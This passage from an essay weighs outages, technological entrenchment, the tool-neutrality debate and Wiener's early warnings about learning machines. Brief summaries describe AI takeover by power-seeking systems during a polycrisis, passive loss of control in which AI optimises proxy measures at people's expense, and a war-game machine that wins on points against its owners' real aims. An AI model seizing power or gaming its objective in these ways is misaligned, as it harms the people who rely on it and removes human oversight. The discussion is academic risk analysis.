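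The first of these alarms came from the handling of test data, the second from a broken part, and the third from a design that could not distinguish sunlight from a rocket. Each time, people found the warning implausible or checked it against other evidence. The alarms strongly support the premise that technology enlarges errors, but they give less support to the argument about entrenchment, because a nuclear war started by mistake would be a catastrophe even for a country of subsistence farmers that did not depend on computers.

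### How dependence removes the fallback

The officers who doubted the false alarms could rely on something else, such as radar or their own judgement. Critics of entrenchment argue that people lose such alternatives as they come to depend on a technology.

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, called part of this process technological momentum. In his account, people can shape a young technology fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, investors and laws, and the people involved have an interest in keeping it going. It then begins to shape society more than society shapes it. One of his examples was the German chemical industry. Engineers at BASF had built enormous high-pressure plants to make ammonia, and after the First World War they looked for other uses for their equipment and skills. By the late 1920s they were making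 petrol from coal. The process cost too much to compete with imported oil, and in 1933 the firm, by then part of IG Farben, turned to Hitler's government for support.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

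Hughes and Collingridge both thought that people could still exert some control over entrenched technology. Hughes noted that American carmakers changed course in the 1970s under pressure from higher oil prices and new regulations. Governments also phased out most uses of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer, after signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987. But manufacturers had years to develop substitutes and switch to them, whereas people facing an outage have far less time and often have no substitute.

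People can also lose the skill they would need during an outage. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators, and a study of doctors has since found some evidence for it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

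The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. Critics pointed out that the doctors were doing many more colonoscopies by the later period, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. In randomised trials, doctors usually find more adenomas with AI than without it. If the study is right, a hospital that adopts AI may find more adenomas on most days but fewer than it used to when the AI fails, even though its doctors are still there.

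Sometimes people do not know what they depend on. In November 2026, an outage hit Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that the outage blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel and that 15 guests suffered injuries. It seems unlikely that people choosing an email service would consider that chlorine alerts might depend on it.

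Still, dependence on a technology doesn't always remove the fallback. Air India rerouted its email during the same outage and kept flying. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, hospitals continued to work, according to a newspaper report quoted by Carbon Brief. Hospitals depend on electricity, but they keep generators because everybody knows a power cut would endanger patients. The premise that dependence removes the fallback is more convincing when nobody has noticed the dependence, or when failure seems too unlikely to justify the cost of a backup.

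### Shared parts and cascades

A society can cope with many separate failures if they happen at different times. Suppose it has 100 essential systems, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that none fails in a given year is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. The chance of five or more failures in the same year is only about 1 in 14 million, and the chance that all 100 systems fail is 0.001^100, or 1 in 10^300.

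Now suppose the systems fail only when a component they all share fails, and that this component also has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. The chance of any failure in a year drops from 9.5% to 0.1%, but any failure now takes down all 100 systems. Each system is as reliable as before, and the average number of system failures is still 0.1 a year. A manager who counts incidents would prefer the shared component, because incidents become much rarer. Over 50 years, however, the chance of losing all 100 systems together is about 4.9%.

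The best reply is that a shared component usually gets better care. A large cloud company probably runs its servers more reliably than most of its customers could. If this made the component fifty times more reliable, the chance of total failure over 50 years would fall to about 0.1%. Whether sharing is dangerous therefore depends on how much more reliable it makes the component, and on whether the customers can cope when it fails. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) similarly argues that AI could make fewer errors than people and still cause larger accidents if one failure brings down a whole interconnected system.

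The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a shared component that few customers had heard of. Other systems find DynamoDB, a database service, through a list of internet addresses, which AWS had automated programs to update. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one of these programs was running unusually late with an old list. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, a second program had put a newer list in place, which the first overwrote. The second program then deleted the old list as out of date, leaving no addresses at all. The automation could not repair the error, so engineers had to repair it manually.

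The only human error that night was in the design, and it surfaced only because the two programs ran at unusually different speeds. The fault was in AWS's Northern Virginia region, but some customers in every other region also lost a function, because part of another database service used a login system in Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies.

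Systems can also fail together because one failure causes the next. If each failure causes R more on average, the first leads to R failures, those lead to R², and so on. For R below 1, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + ... = 1/(1−R), which is 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Small changes in R matter most when it is close to 1, since going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the expected total from 50 to 100. If R is 1 or more, a cascade can continue until it runs out of systems or reaches a barrier.

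The formula assumes that there is always another system left to fail, so the average would be lower in a society with only 100 systems. The average can also be misleading. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, then at R = 0.99 about half of all cascades stop after one or two failures, and a few very large ones bring the average up to 100. A society could therefore be close to the dangerous value for years and see mostly small outages.

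The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was a cascade of this kind. Earlier that day, the power flowing through the European grid began to oscillate. Operators stopped the oscillations, but their measures also raised the voltage in Spain. Many wind and solar plants could not help lower it because they were not set up to respond to voltage, and some conventional power stations helped less than the rules required. Operators had devices that could lower the voltage, but they had to connect them by hand and ran out of time.

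Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, to protect themselves. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it up further and more generators disconnected. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by a panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the timings. Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation at 12:32:57, another 727 at 12:33:16 and another 928 one second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first of these losses, the power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Emergency systems automatically cut off some customers, but this could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. The panel found no single root cause.

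Each of these losses was larger than the one before, as expected with R above 1. But the cascade stopped at the border, apart from a brief disturbance in a corner of France, because engineers had designed the lines to disconnect in such an emergency. R can therefore be high within one network and close to zero between that network and its neighbours, depending on what people have built between them.

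### Repairs that need the broken system

Power stations usually need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators need either a live connection to another country or special units that can start without outside power, known as "black-start" units. Spain used both. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, re-energised its first substation through the link with France ten minutes after the blackout. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some black-start units failed to start, and that several network operators and large users had trouble communicating. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that one of the panel's leaders later recommended more frequent black-start tests and a guarantee that telecommunications would keep working for at least 24 hours.

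AWS had similar trouble. Its engineers restored the missing addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but customers had problems for nearly twelve hours more. During the fault, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts took so long that they timed out, which created more work. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and admits that its engineers had no established procedure for it. They reduced the incoming work and restarted machines selectively until the system caught up. Early in the outage, a fault in the account system also prevented customers from opening support cases.

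Microsoft's outage in November 2026 followed a similar course. *Microsoft outage* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports that the company's executives blamed a months-old bug, malfunctioning internal connections and server capacity. Each problem might have been easy to fix alone, but together they were much harder, as Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict. An early account, Head Topics' *Microsoft 365 Global Outage Disrupts Services for Millions* (2026), describes servers that came back, stopped responding when users returned, and left the remaining servers with more traffic than they could handle.

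In all these cases, the repairers still had something that worked. Spain could draw power from France, AWS had engineers who could reach its machines, and CrowdStrike's customers had staff who could fix computers in person. Recovery does depend to a degree on the failed systems, which is why outages last longer than the original fault. That dependence would prevent recovery only if the failure also disabled every alternative the repairers could use.

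### From an outage to a collapse

The four outages came from different industries, but all of them ended within days.

| Outage | Main cause | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Mismatch between an update and the software reading it | 8.5 million Windows computers | Over 97% back in five days, about 99% in ten |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | High voltage that disconnected one group of generators after another | Almost 60 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
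| AWS, October 2025 | Timing fault between two automatic programs | Customers in Northern Virginia and some elsewhere | About 14.5 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Old bug, internal connections and server capacity | Businesses and public bodies in several countries | More than 12 hours |

The CrowdStrike percentages, from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), compare the number of computers online with the number the week before the update, a count that normally varies by about 1%. The Iberian times run until operators had restored the high-voltage grids, which Power Peak Digest puts at 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain. Spain had restored almost all demand by 07:00, more than eighteen hours after the blackout. Entrepreneur says the Microsoft outage affected more than 450 million people, but Financial Express gives this figure as the number of paid subscriptions,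 so it doesn't measure how many people lost service. British police forces could not receive online crime reports, and a trade body warned that prescriptions might be late. One estimate put insured losses at between $300 million and $500 million.

None of these outages came close to causing a collapse. According to Digital Substation, Spain and Portugal lost their entire national load, but the blackout was short. Outages threaten a society's survival when they last longer than its reserves, such as fuel for hospital generators, food in shops and water in tanks. Most of these reserves last longer than sixteen hours.

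Societies have also survived much longer failures. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and some neighbourhoods waited about eleven months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the hurricane and its aftermath caused 2,975 deaths on an island of about three million people, but its government and society continued to function. Ukraine has continued to function as a state despite years of Russian attacks on its power stations. In the fourteenth century the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of all Europeans, and most of the kingdoms it struck survived.

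A critic of entrenchment can reasonably reply that most medieval Europeans grew food themselves or lived near someone who did, so their survival is weak evidence about a modern city that depends on refrigerated lorries and electronic payments. Puerto Rico and Ukraine received large amounts of outside help, but if a component used worldwide failed, no unaffected region would be left to send it. The four recent outages also left most equipment intact. Replacing a large electrical transformer can take more than a year, so an error that destroyed hundreds of them would cause a blackout that is much harder to recover from.

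But these answers describe an event that has not happened. The argument needs a sixth premise, that a failure could disable essential systems almost everywhere for longer than people's reserves would last. The existing evidence makes large simultaneous outages likely, but it gives much less reason to expect one that nobody could repair before reserves ran out. A record of only a few years cannot rule out such an outage.

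### Collapse through accumulated damage

A civilisation might collapse after many small failures rather than one enormous outage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable decline). On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes it in one abrupt event. On her accumulative hypothesis, a long series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until a shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

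In Kasirzadeh's account, a small disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model, spreads to other systems that depend on it. The effects grow as other systems build on the faulty output, or as the disturbance returns to its starting point and begins again. At some threshold, the whole network changes abruptly, as a glass shatters under increasing pressure. Society may recover along the way, but each recovery leaves it a little more fragile.

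Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people stop saying what they think. Trading programs make markets less stable, and people trust neither the media nor public institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Spain and Portugal got through their blackout in a day, but a society in this condition might not.

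If Kasirzadeh is right, recovery from the recent outages is less reassuring than it appears, because people can restore a service without restoring the trust or spare capacity that the outage used up. But people also learn from failures. CrowdStrike added the missing checks and began to release updates in stages, and AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until its engineers could correct it. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the grid operators' association ENTSO-E, describes its panel's proposed solutions as ones that operators could already deploy. The accumulative hypothesis requires damage to build up faster than people make such improvements, and Kasirzadeh doesn't try to show that it will. She leaves the value of the critical threshold to other work and says that the time axis on her graph is purely illustrative.

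One possible test comes from ecology. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If accumulated damage were bringing society closer to collapse, similar outages should take longer to repair over time. Comparing the four outages cannot test this, because a power grid and a security update have too little in common, but comparing records of many outages of the same kind might.

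Bales explores a related possibility, which he calls a polycrisis. In his model, AI causes several distinct harms, the harms make one another much worse, and the result is bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The second step is the most important for entrenchment. Bales supports it by describing how some harms could reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest that weakens the state. Frequent emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid at its peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to act. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

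In the cascade formula, these are all ways earlier failures could raise R for later ones. A rising R would be more serious than a fixed R just below 1, because a society could start in a safe range and move out of it. But R can also fall. Bales accepts that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI might strengthen governments or cyber-defence. He sets these possibilities aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. He claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study, so his paper offers no reason to call it probable.

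Two of the routes to catastrophe that Bales describes do not require the technology to break down. In one, wealth and power become concentrated in very few hands and stay there. The other is passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions to AI and competition makes this hard to reverse, because any company or government that stopped would fall behind. The AI systems might work reliably throughout while optimising for measures such as economic output at the expense of what people care about.

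Bales's remaining route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power. He lists several reasons to doubt that AI could seize control of society as it is now. But he thinks a takeover would be easier in a society already in a polycrisis, because AI systems would hold much of the power from the start and people would be less able to notice the danger or agree on a response. Someone who believes autonomous systems are a distinct risk therefore also has a reason to worry about entrenchment.

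## Whether tools are neutral

Some defenders of the amplification view would correct the user and leave the tool alone. They rely on the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that only a tool's uses can be good or bad. American gun-rights campaigners express it in the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Scientists and engineers often accept the thesis, but most philosophers of technology do not.

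Some of the disagreement arises because people who call tools "neutral" may mean any of three claims:

- The no-value claim is that an artefact has no moral value in itself.
- The no-effect claim is that an artefact does not alter the likelihood of harm, because people who want to do harm will find another way and other people will do none.
- The users-only claim is that only the people who use an artefact answer for the harm it does.

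The no-value claim can be true when the other two are false. Ice on a pavement has no moral value, but it makes broken bones more likely. A landlord who should have cleared it may be responsible for a fall that the pedestrian could not have avoided. Unlike ice, artefacts are made for a purpose, and philosophers disagree about whether that purpose gives the artefacts themselves moral value.

### Pitt's search for values in a bridge

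Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, gave the most explicit defence of the no-value claim in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what that person does. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs his argument in three steps:

1. If artefacts hold values in more than a trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values in them empirically.
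2. Nobody can identify values in artefacts empirically.
3. Artefacts therefore hold no values, or hold them only in a trivial sense.

To support the second step, Pitt imagines a drawing of a road bridge and asks his opponents to point to the value in it. The drawing gives the height of the bridge above the road and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in it marks one number as a moral choice and the other as ordinary engineering. Looking at the finished bridge does not help either, because values, unlike bricks, have no colour or weight.

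Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would hold. The football stadium at his university might mean prestige to the president and a step towards a professional career to a player. An artefact may also work against the values its designer supposedly built into it. If low bridges led manufacturers to sell lower buses, a bridge intended to keep bus passengers out would let them in.

In the trivial sense, technology has values because people make value judgements when they design it. An engineer who chooses a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling over a safer one has judged how much risk is acceptable, and Pitt grants that the ceiling reflects this judgement. But he thinks every human decision involves such judgements, so being value-laden doesn't set technology apart. He also suspects that people who say technology has values want to blame machines for their own choices.

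In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) points out that Pitt claims artefacts cannot hold moral values, which is stronger than claiming that most do not. One possible counterexample would therefore refute him, even if hammers and most other artefacts are neutral. Heyndels also describes a weaker thesis, that artefacts do hold values but these always conflict and cancel out, and doubts that anyone could make sense of such a calculation.

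### The dispute over Moses's bridges

Pitt chose a bridge because the best-known example against neutrality also involves bridges. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes about two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways, many of them unusually low and some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks for half a century, supposedly specified this height to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. Poor and Black New Yorkers mostly travelled by public transport, so the bridges would have made it harder for them to reach Jones Beach, a park Moses had built. He also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner relied on a biography by Robert Caro for this account, and concluded that an object's design can settle a political question before anyone uses the object.

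The story may be wrong. Joerges, in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, calls it a parable that "turns out to be counterfactual". Buses could reach the beaches by many other roads, so the low bridges may have kept few people away. Philosophers still use the example, and Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) discuss it before turning to social media algorithms.

Heyndels replies that the history hardly matters, because an imaginary bridge would work just as well as a counterexample to a claim about what is possible. This is a fair reply when the dispute is about the no-value claim, but an imaginary bridge is not evidence that real designs change what happens to people. If Jones Beach would have been just as segregated with high bridges, then Moses's bridges made little difference, despite his bad intention.

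Pitt can say that any prejudice was in Moses and not in his bridges. This defends the claim that tools have no values, but it undermines the claim that only users are responsible for harm. The users of the bridges were motorists driving to the beach, who had done nothing wrong. If Moses was to blame, designers as well as users have to answer for harm.

Winner's less famous examples do not depend on the disputed history of the bridges. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled workers had, but McCormick wanted to get rid of those workers because they had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

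The effects of the mechanical tomato harvester are harder to blame on anyone. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that reduced costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s roughly 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner knows of nobody who thinks the developers planned this. The example counts against the no-effect claim, but a defender of the no-value claim can accept it, because the harvester could have had these effects without anyone having put a bad value into it.

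Winner also considers technologies that might require a particular kind of politics wherever people adopt them. He quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who feared that only a totalitarian society could rely safely on nuclear power. France has generated most of its electricity from nuclear power for decades and is still a democracy, so Hayes's prediction looks too strong. Winner calls such arguments much more troublesome than his other examples.

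### Miller and Heyndels on purposes

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. Miller thinks the first rests on confusing whether a value is present with whether anyone can find it. For example, a blind person might admire excellence in archery but be unable to recognise an excellent archer. Heyndels finds this unconvincing, since the blind person could learn a lot from how the archer talks and draws the bow. Even if she could not, other people could identify the archer's skill, and Pitt's premise does not require that everyone can.

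Miller challenges the second premise with a test. An artefact holds a value if one of its functions involves that value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A city bench with high bars between the seats could pass this test because the bars stop homeless people from lying down. But the bars might also help elderly people to stand up. An investigator could not choose between these explanations by examining the bench alone, and would have to find out why the city bought it.

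Heyndels thinks such an investigation is respectable, and that Pitt is wrong to describe artefacts as if they were only physical objects. A physicist could record the mass and shape of a broken hammer without mentioning that it was broken, because that depends on what a hammer is for. Historians can discover what designers intended, and social scientists can discover effects that nobody intended, such as a camera following a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels concludes that an artefact embodies a moral value if its intended purpose is good or bad and most people use it for that purpose. The value can change if most people later use the artefact for something else.

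This answers Pitt's demand for evidence, but he could still say that the evidence is about people. A detective who infers a motive from a crime scene attributes it to a person, not to the room. Heyndels comes close to agreeing, holding that the values in artefacts derive from what people intended or culpably overlooked, and that people are still responsible. Much of the remaining dispute over the no-value claim therefore seems to be about how to describe facts that both sides accept.

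Miller believes that more is at stake than wording, partly because artefacts last. The builders of the New York subway did not make it accessible to disabled people, and adding access now would mean digging up much of the system and moving water and electricity lines. A decision built into tunnels can go on excluding people after almost everyone regrets it. This is an important difference between technology and many other decisions, but it concerns the tunnels' effects and would be just as true if the tunnels held no values.

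Another reason is that belief in neutrality can make people careless about what they build. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work, and that the apparent moral neutrality of technology had left them without scruples. Miller also uses the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. Unlike ordinary crematoria, the camps' furnaces had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep each person's ashes separate, differences that only mass murder explains.

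Miller argues from this that engineers who accept neutrality would have to weigh the good uses of a death camp against the bad ones. But the neutrality thesis does not imply that every artefact has good uses. A defender can say that some artefacts have no acceptable use, that only bad people would want them, and that nobody should build them.

### How technology changes what decent people do

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, formulates neutrality as a claim about consequences and leaves aside where values are located. The claim is that an invention can do more harm than good only if people have "vicious" preferences about using it or decent users act in ignorance. A vicious preference is one that deserves condemnation merely for being held, such as wanting an innocent person to suffer. Ordinary impatience and a limited willingness to make sacrifices do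 not count. The clause about ignorance covers cases such as thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug that people used without knowing its disastrous side effects.

Morrow then looks for inventions that do more harm than good even though their users are decent and well informed. He notes that inventions reduce the money, time or effort needed to do something. People may then act differently while still wanting the same things as before, and the combined result can be bad for all of them.

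His main example is overfishing, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose ten boats share a fishery. A boat that overfishes catches extra fish worth 5, but reduces the future catch of every boat, including its own, by 0.6. With traditional nets, the extra work costs 6. The boat would end up with 5 − 6 − 0.6 = −1.6, so nobody overfishes. Industrial equipment reduces the cost of the extra work to 1. Each boat now gains 5 − 1 − 0.6 = 3.4 by overfishing, whatever the others do. When all ten overfish, each ends up with 5 − 1 − (10 × 0.6) = −2, which is worse than before the equipment was invented. A boat that stopped alone would do even worse, at −(9 × 0.6) = −5.4.

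Morrow gives a similar account of nuclear weapons. A country could become a great power by building a nuclear arsenal while others had none, but the chance of collective annihilation rose as all the great powers built their own. He also argues that inventions can appeal to people's impatience, to their detriment. Television, for example, can draw people away from learning an instrument or attending community meetings, which would benefit them more in the long run.

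Morrow argues that overfishing isn't necessarily vicious, because morality doesn't demand constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. He adds that even if such selfishness is a fault, nearly everyone has it. Saying that technology would be harmless among saints is like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on the human body's susceptibility to poison.

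According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), however, a fisherman who understands the shared problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. In the invented example, a boat that stopped would lose 3.4 but save the other nine a total of 5.4, so the criticism seems fair. Morrow's reply is more convincing if the fish will disappear whatever one boat does. But in both cases the same crews would not have overfished with traditional nets, so blaming them does not support the no-effect claim, even if it supports the users-only claim.

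The same essay points out that technology can also make good behaviour easier. Cheap monitoring, for example, could help a fishing community enforce a quota.

### Which claims survive

The objections have different targets, so a defender of neutrality can lose one argument without losing the others.

| Objection | Artefacts have no moral value | Artefacts do not alter the likelihood of harm | Only users answer for harm |
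|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's bridges | Challenged, if a design can itself be prejudiced | Challenged only if the bridges kept people away | Challenged, because Moses was the designer |
| Winner's tomato harvester | Not affected | Challenged | Not affected |
| Miller on lasting designs | Challenged | Challenged | Challenged, because engineers share responsibility |
| Heyndels on functions | Challenged | Challenged by harmful side effects | Challenged, because makers can be culpably ignorant |
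| Morrow on costs | Not affected | Challenged | Challenged, if decent users are blameless |

The no-value claim is the most defensible. *All Technology is Value-neutral* supports it by arguing that only persons hold values, while accepting that technologies can advance or undermine the values people hold. This position is consistent, but it requires giving up the no-effect claim.

### Five objects, with the same people

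One way to test the no-effect claim is to compare what happens when the same people, with unchanged intentions, tempers and skills, have an object and when they don't. If the claim is true, harm should be equally likely in both cases. The comparisons below rest on ordinary knowledge of the objects, not controlled measurements.

A kitchen knife fits the claim that tools are neutral fairly well. Miller's example is a knife that can be used to murder an innocent person or to peel fruit for a starving one. Removing every sharp blade from a house would mean fewer cut fingers and perhaps fewer deaths, but removing one knife makes little difference, because the cook is only inconvenienced and an attacker can pick up another knife or a heavy pan.

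A **handgun** has fewer good substitutes. In a sudden quarrel, an angry person with a knife instead has to get close to the victim, who may run away or fight back, and stab wounds are less often fatal than gunshot wounds. The same anger is therefore more likely to cause a death when the person has a gun. *A Philosophy of Gun Violence* (2022) goes further and argues that guns are predisposed to one intentional use.

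Some writers think that a gun also changes the person who holds it. An essay from Santa Clara University argues that having a gun does not compel anyone to kill but can incline its owner to act in certain ways. Personal accounts differ. Miller carried a rifle for about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. But Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, recalled feeling like a superhero and knowing that he would eventually fire it. Even if most people react as Miller did, the claim that handguns have no effect is false, because a gun makes an attack deadlier without changing anyone's character.

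Guns can also affect a whole society. *On Guns and other Devices* describes how the Tokugawa government in seventeenth-century Japan brought gun makers under its control, apparently because an untrained person with a gun could kill a samurai who had practised with a sword since childhood. Aristocratic rule then lasted for about 250 years. But the government also closed the country to foreign contact and suppressed Christianity, so it is unclear how much of this stability came from the shortage of guns.

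A speed bump reduces harm without improving anybody's morals. Drivers are still in a hurry, but they slow down to avoid damaging their cars. This is Morrow's point about costs, applied to a good end. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue that some artefacts of this kind hold a value because their function is hard to separate from it. Their example is a sea dike, whose function is to protect people from floods. Someone who thinks artefacts hold no values could reply that a speed bump only slows vehicles, which is bad at the entrance to an ambulance station. Both sides can still agree that the bump changes what drivers do.

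A landmine can hurt someone long after its user has left. Suppose that soldiers lay mines to defend a village and go home when the war ends. Twenty years later, a child steps on one. Without the mine, the child would have crossed the field unharmed. Nobody present wanted to hurt anyone, and the soldiers may have had decent reasons for laying it. The officials who failed to clear the field, or the manufacturer that left out a disarming mechanism, might deserve more blame than the soldiers. The users-only claim is therefore doubtful here, even if the explosive has no moral value.

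A **nuclear warhead** can make harm less likely but catastrophe more likely. Two hostile governments might fight without warheads but avoid war if both have them. Suppose, for illustration, that without warheads there is a 40% chance of a war that kills 5 million people. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 × 5 million = 2 million. If warheads reduce the chance of war to 4% but the war would kill 200 million people, the expected number is 0.04 × 200 million = 8 million, four times as many. The false alarms at NORAD could have started a catastrophe only because the warheads existed.

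### What neutrality establishes about catastrophe

The no-value claim does not establish where a catastrophe would come from. A volcano has no moral value and no user, but a large enough eruption could still devastate a country. Similarly, someone who thinks autonomous systems are a distinct danger can agree with Pitt that machines hold no values. Pitt's opponents would also learn little about catastrophe by winning the argument, since a bridge can embody prejudice without threatening civilisation.

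Defenders of the amplification view cannot consistently accept the no-effect claim, even though it would better support a focus on correcting or punishing users. If a tool made no difference, there would be little point in changing it, but amplification implies that a tool can make society-wide harm more likely. That gives governments a reason to consider restricting some dangerous tools, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

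The claim that only users are to blame for the harm a tool does is hard to defend, even for simple tools, if the designer was careless. The weaker claim that some person is responsible for every such harm holds in most of the examples. The exception would be a case like Morrow's, in which everyone behaved decently and the result was still bad.

For tools, neutrality gives some support to the amplification view. As Morrow summarises it, the basic argument for neutrality starts from the premise that an invention affects the world only through someone's use of it or through other people's reactions to its possible use. This is plausible for a hammer or a handgun, and it means that nobody can predict the harm from a tool without knowing what its users want. A landmine fits the premise less well because it can kill long after the last decision to use it, though it can explode only where somebody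 left it.

An autonomous system selects its own means, so some of its effects may depend on choices that no user made. The IEET essay accepts that neutrality may be less attractive once technology has preferences of its own and acts on them. Anyone extending the neutrality argument from tools to autonomous systems therefore has to show that a system's choice of means is just another way its user acts.

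## What makes a system autonomous, and why that might be a separate risk

In 1960 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that machines able to learn were slipping out of their makers' control. His main example was a checkers program of the kind that Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written. Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later, arguing that a machine's apparent choices are really its programmer's.

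### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change what it was doing. Wiener accepted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but thought this might take them far longer than the machine takes to act, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall even though the brakes work.

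The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews its earlier games, calculates which weights would best have separated wins from losses, and uses those weights from then on. After 10 to 20 hours of learning this way, one checkers program could beat its programmer. People who had played against such programs reported tactics that nobody had foreseen.

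Wiener expected armies to use the same method as the checkers-playing machine. No country could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles. If people cannot interrupt a machine in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

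Samuel replied that September. His main point, as given in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, was that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from rare malfunctions, produces only what somebody put into it. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a newspaper page from the same year on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat.

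Samuel held this view for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings", which summarizes the amplification view.

### What programmers put in, and what they understand

The claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in can mean two things. It may mean that the machine's program, its data and what happens to it determine its output. This is true of most computers, and Wiener didn't deny it. It may instead mean that the programmer intended or could foresee the output, which was false even of Samuel's checkers program. Samuel supplied the rules and a method for learning from experience, but the program learned how to judge positions itself, and its judgements became better than his.

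Samuel explained in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) that the program used no information unknown to people. It beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This is a good explanation, but it supports Wiener's point that people cannot follow such an analysis in time to act on it.

Samuel had a better argument about control. He told Burck that machines would become more intelligent only as people understood thinking better, and that people's control would grow with their understanding. This argument was reasonable when programmers wrote every rule, but it does not fit the neural networks behind most current AI systems, in which a training algorithm adjusts billions of connection strengths until the outputs improve. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviours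 that training produces.

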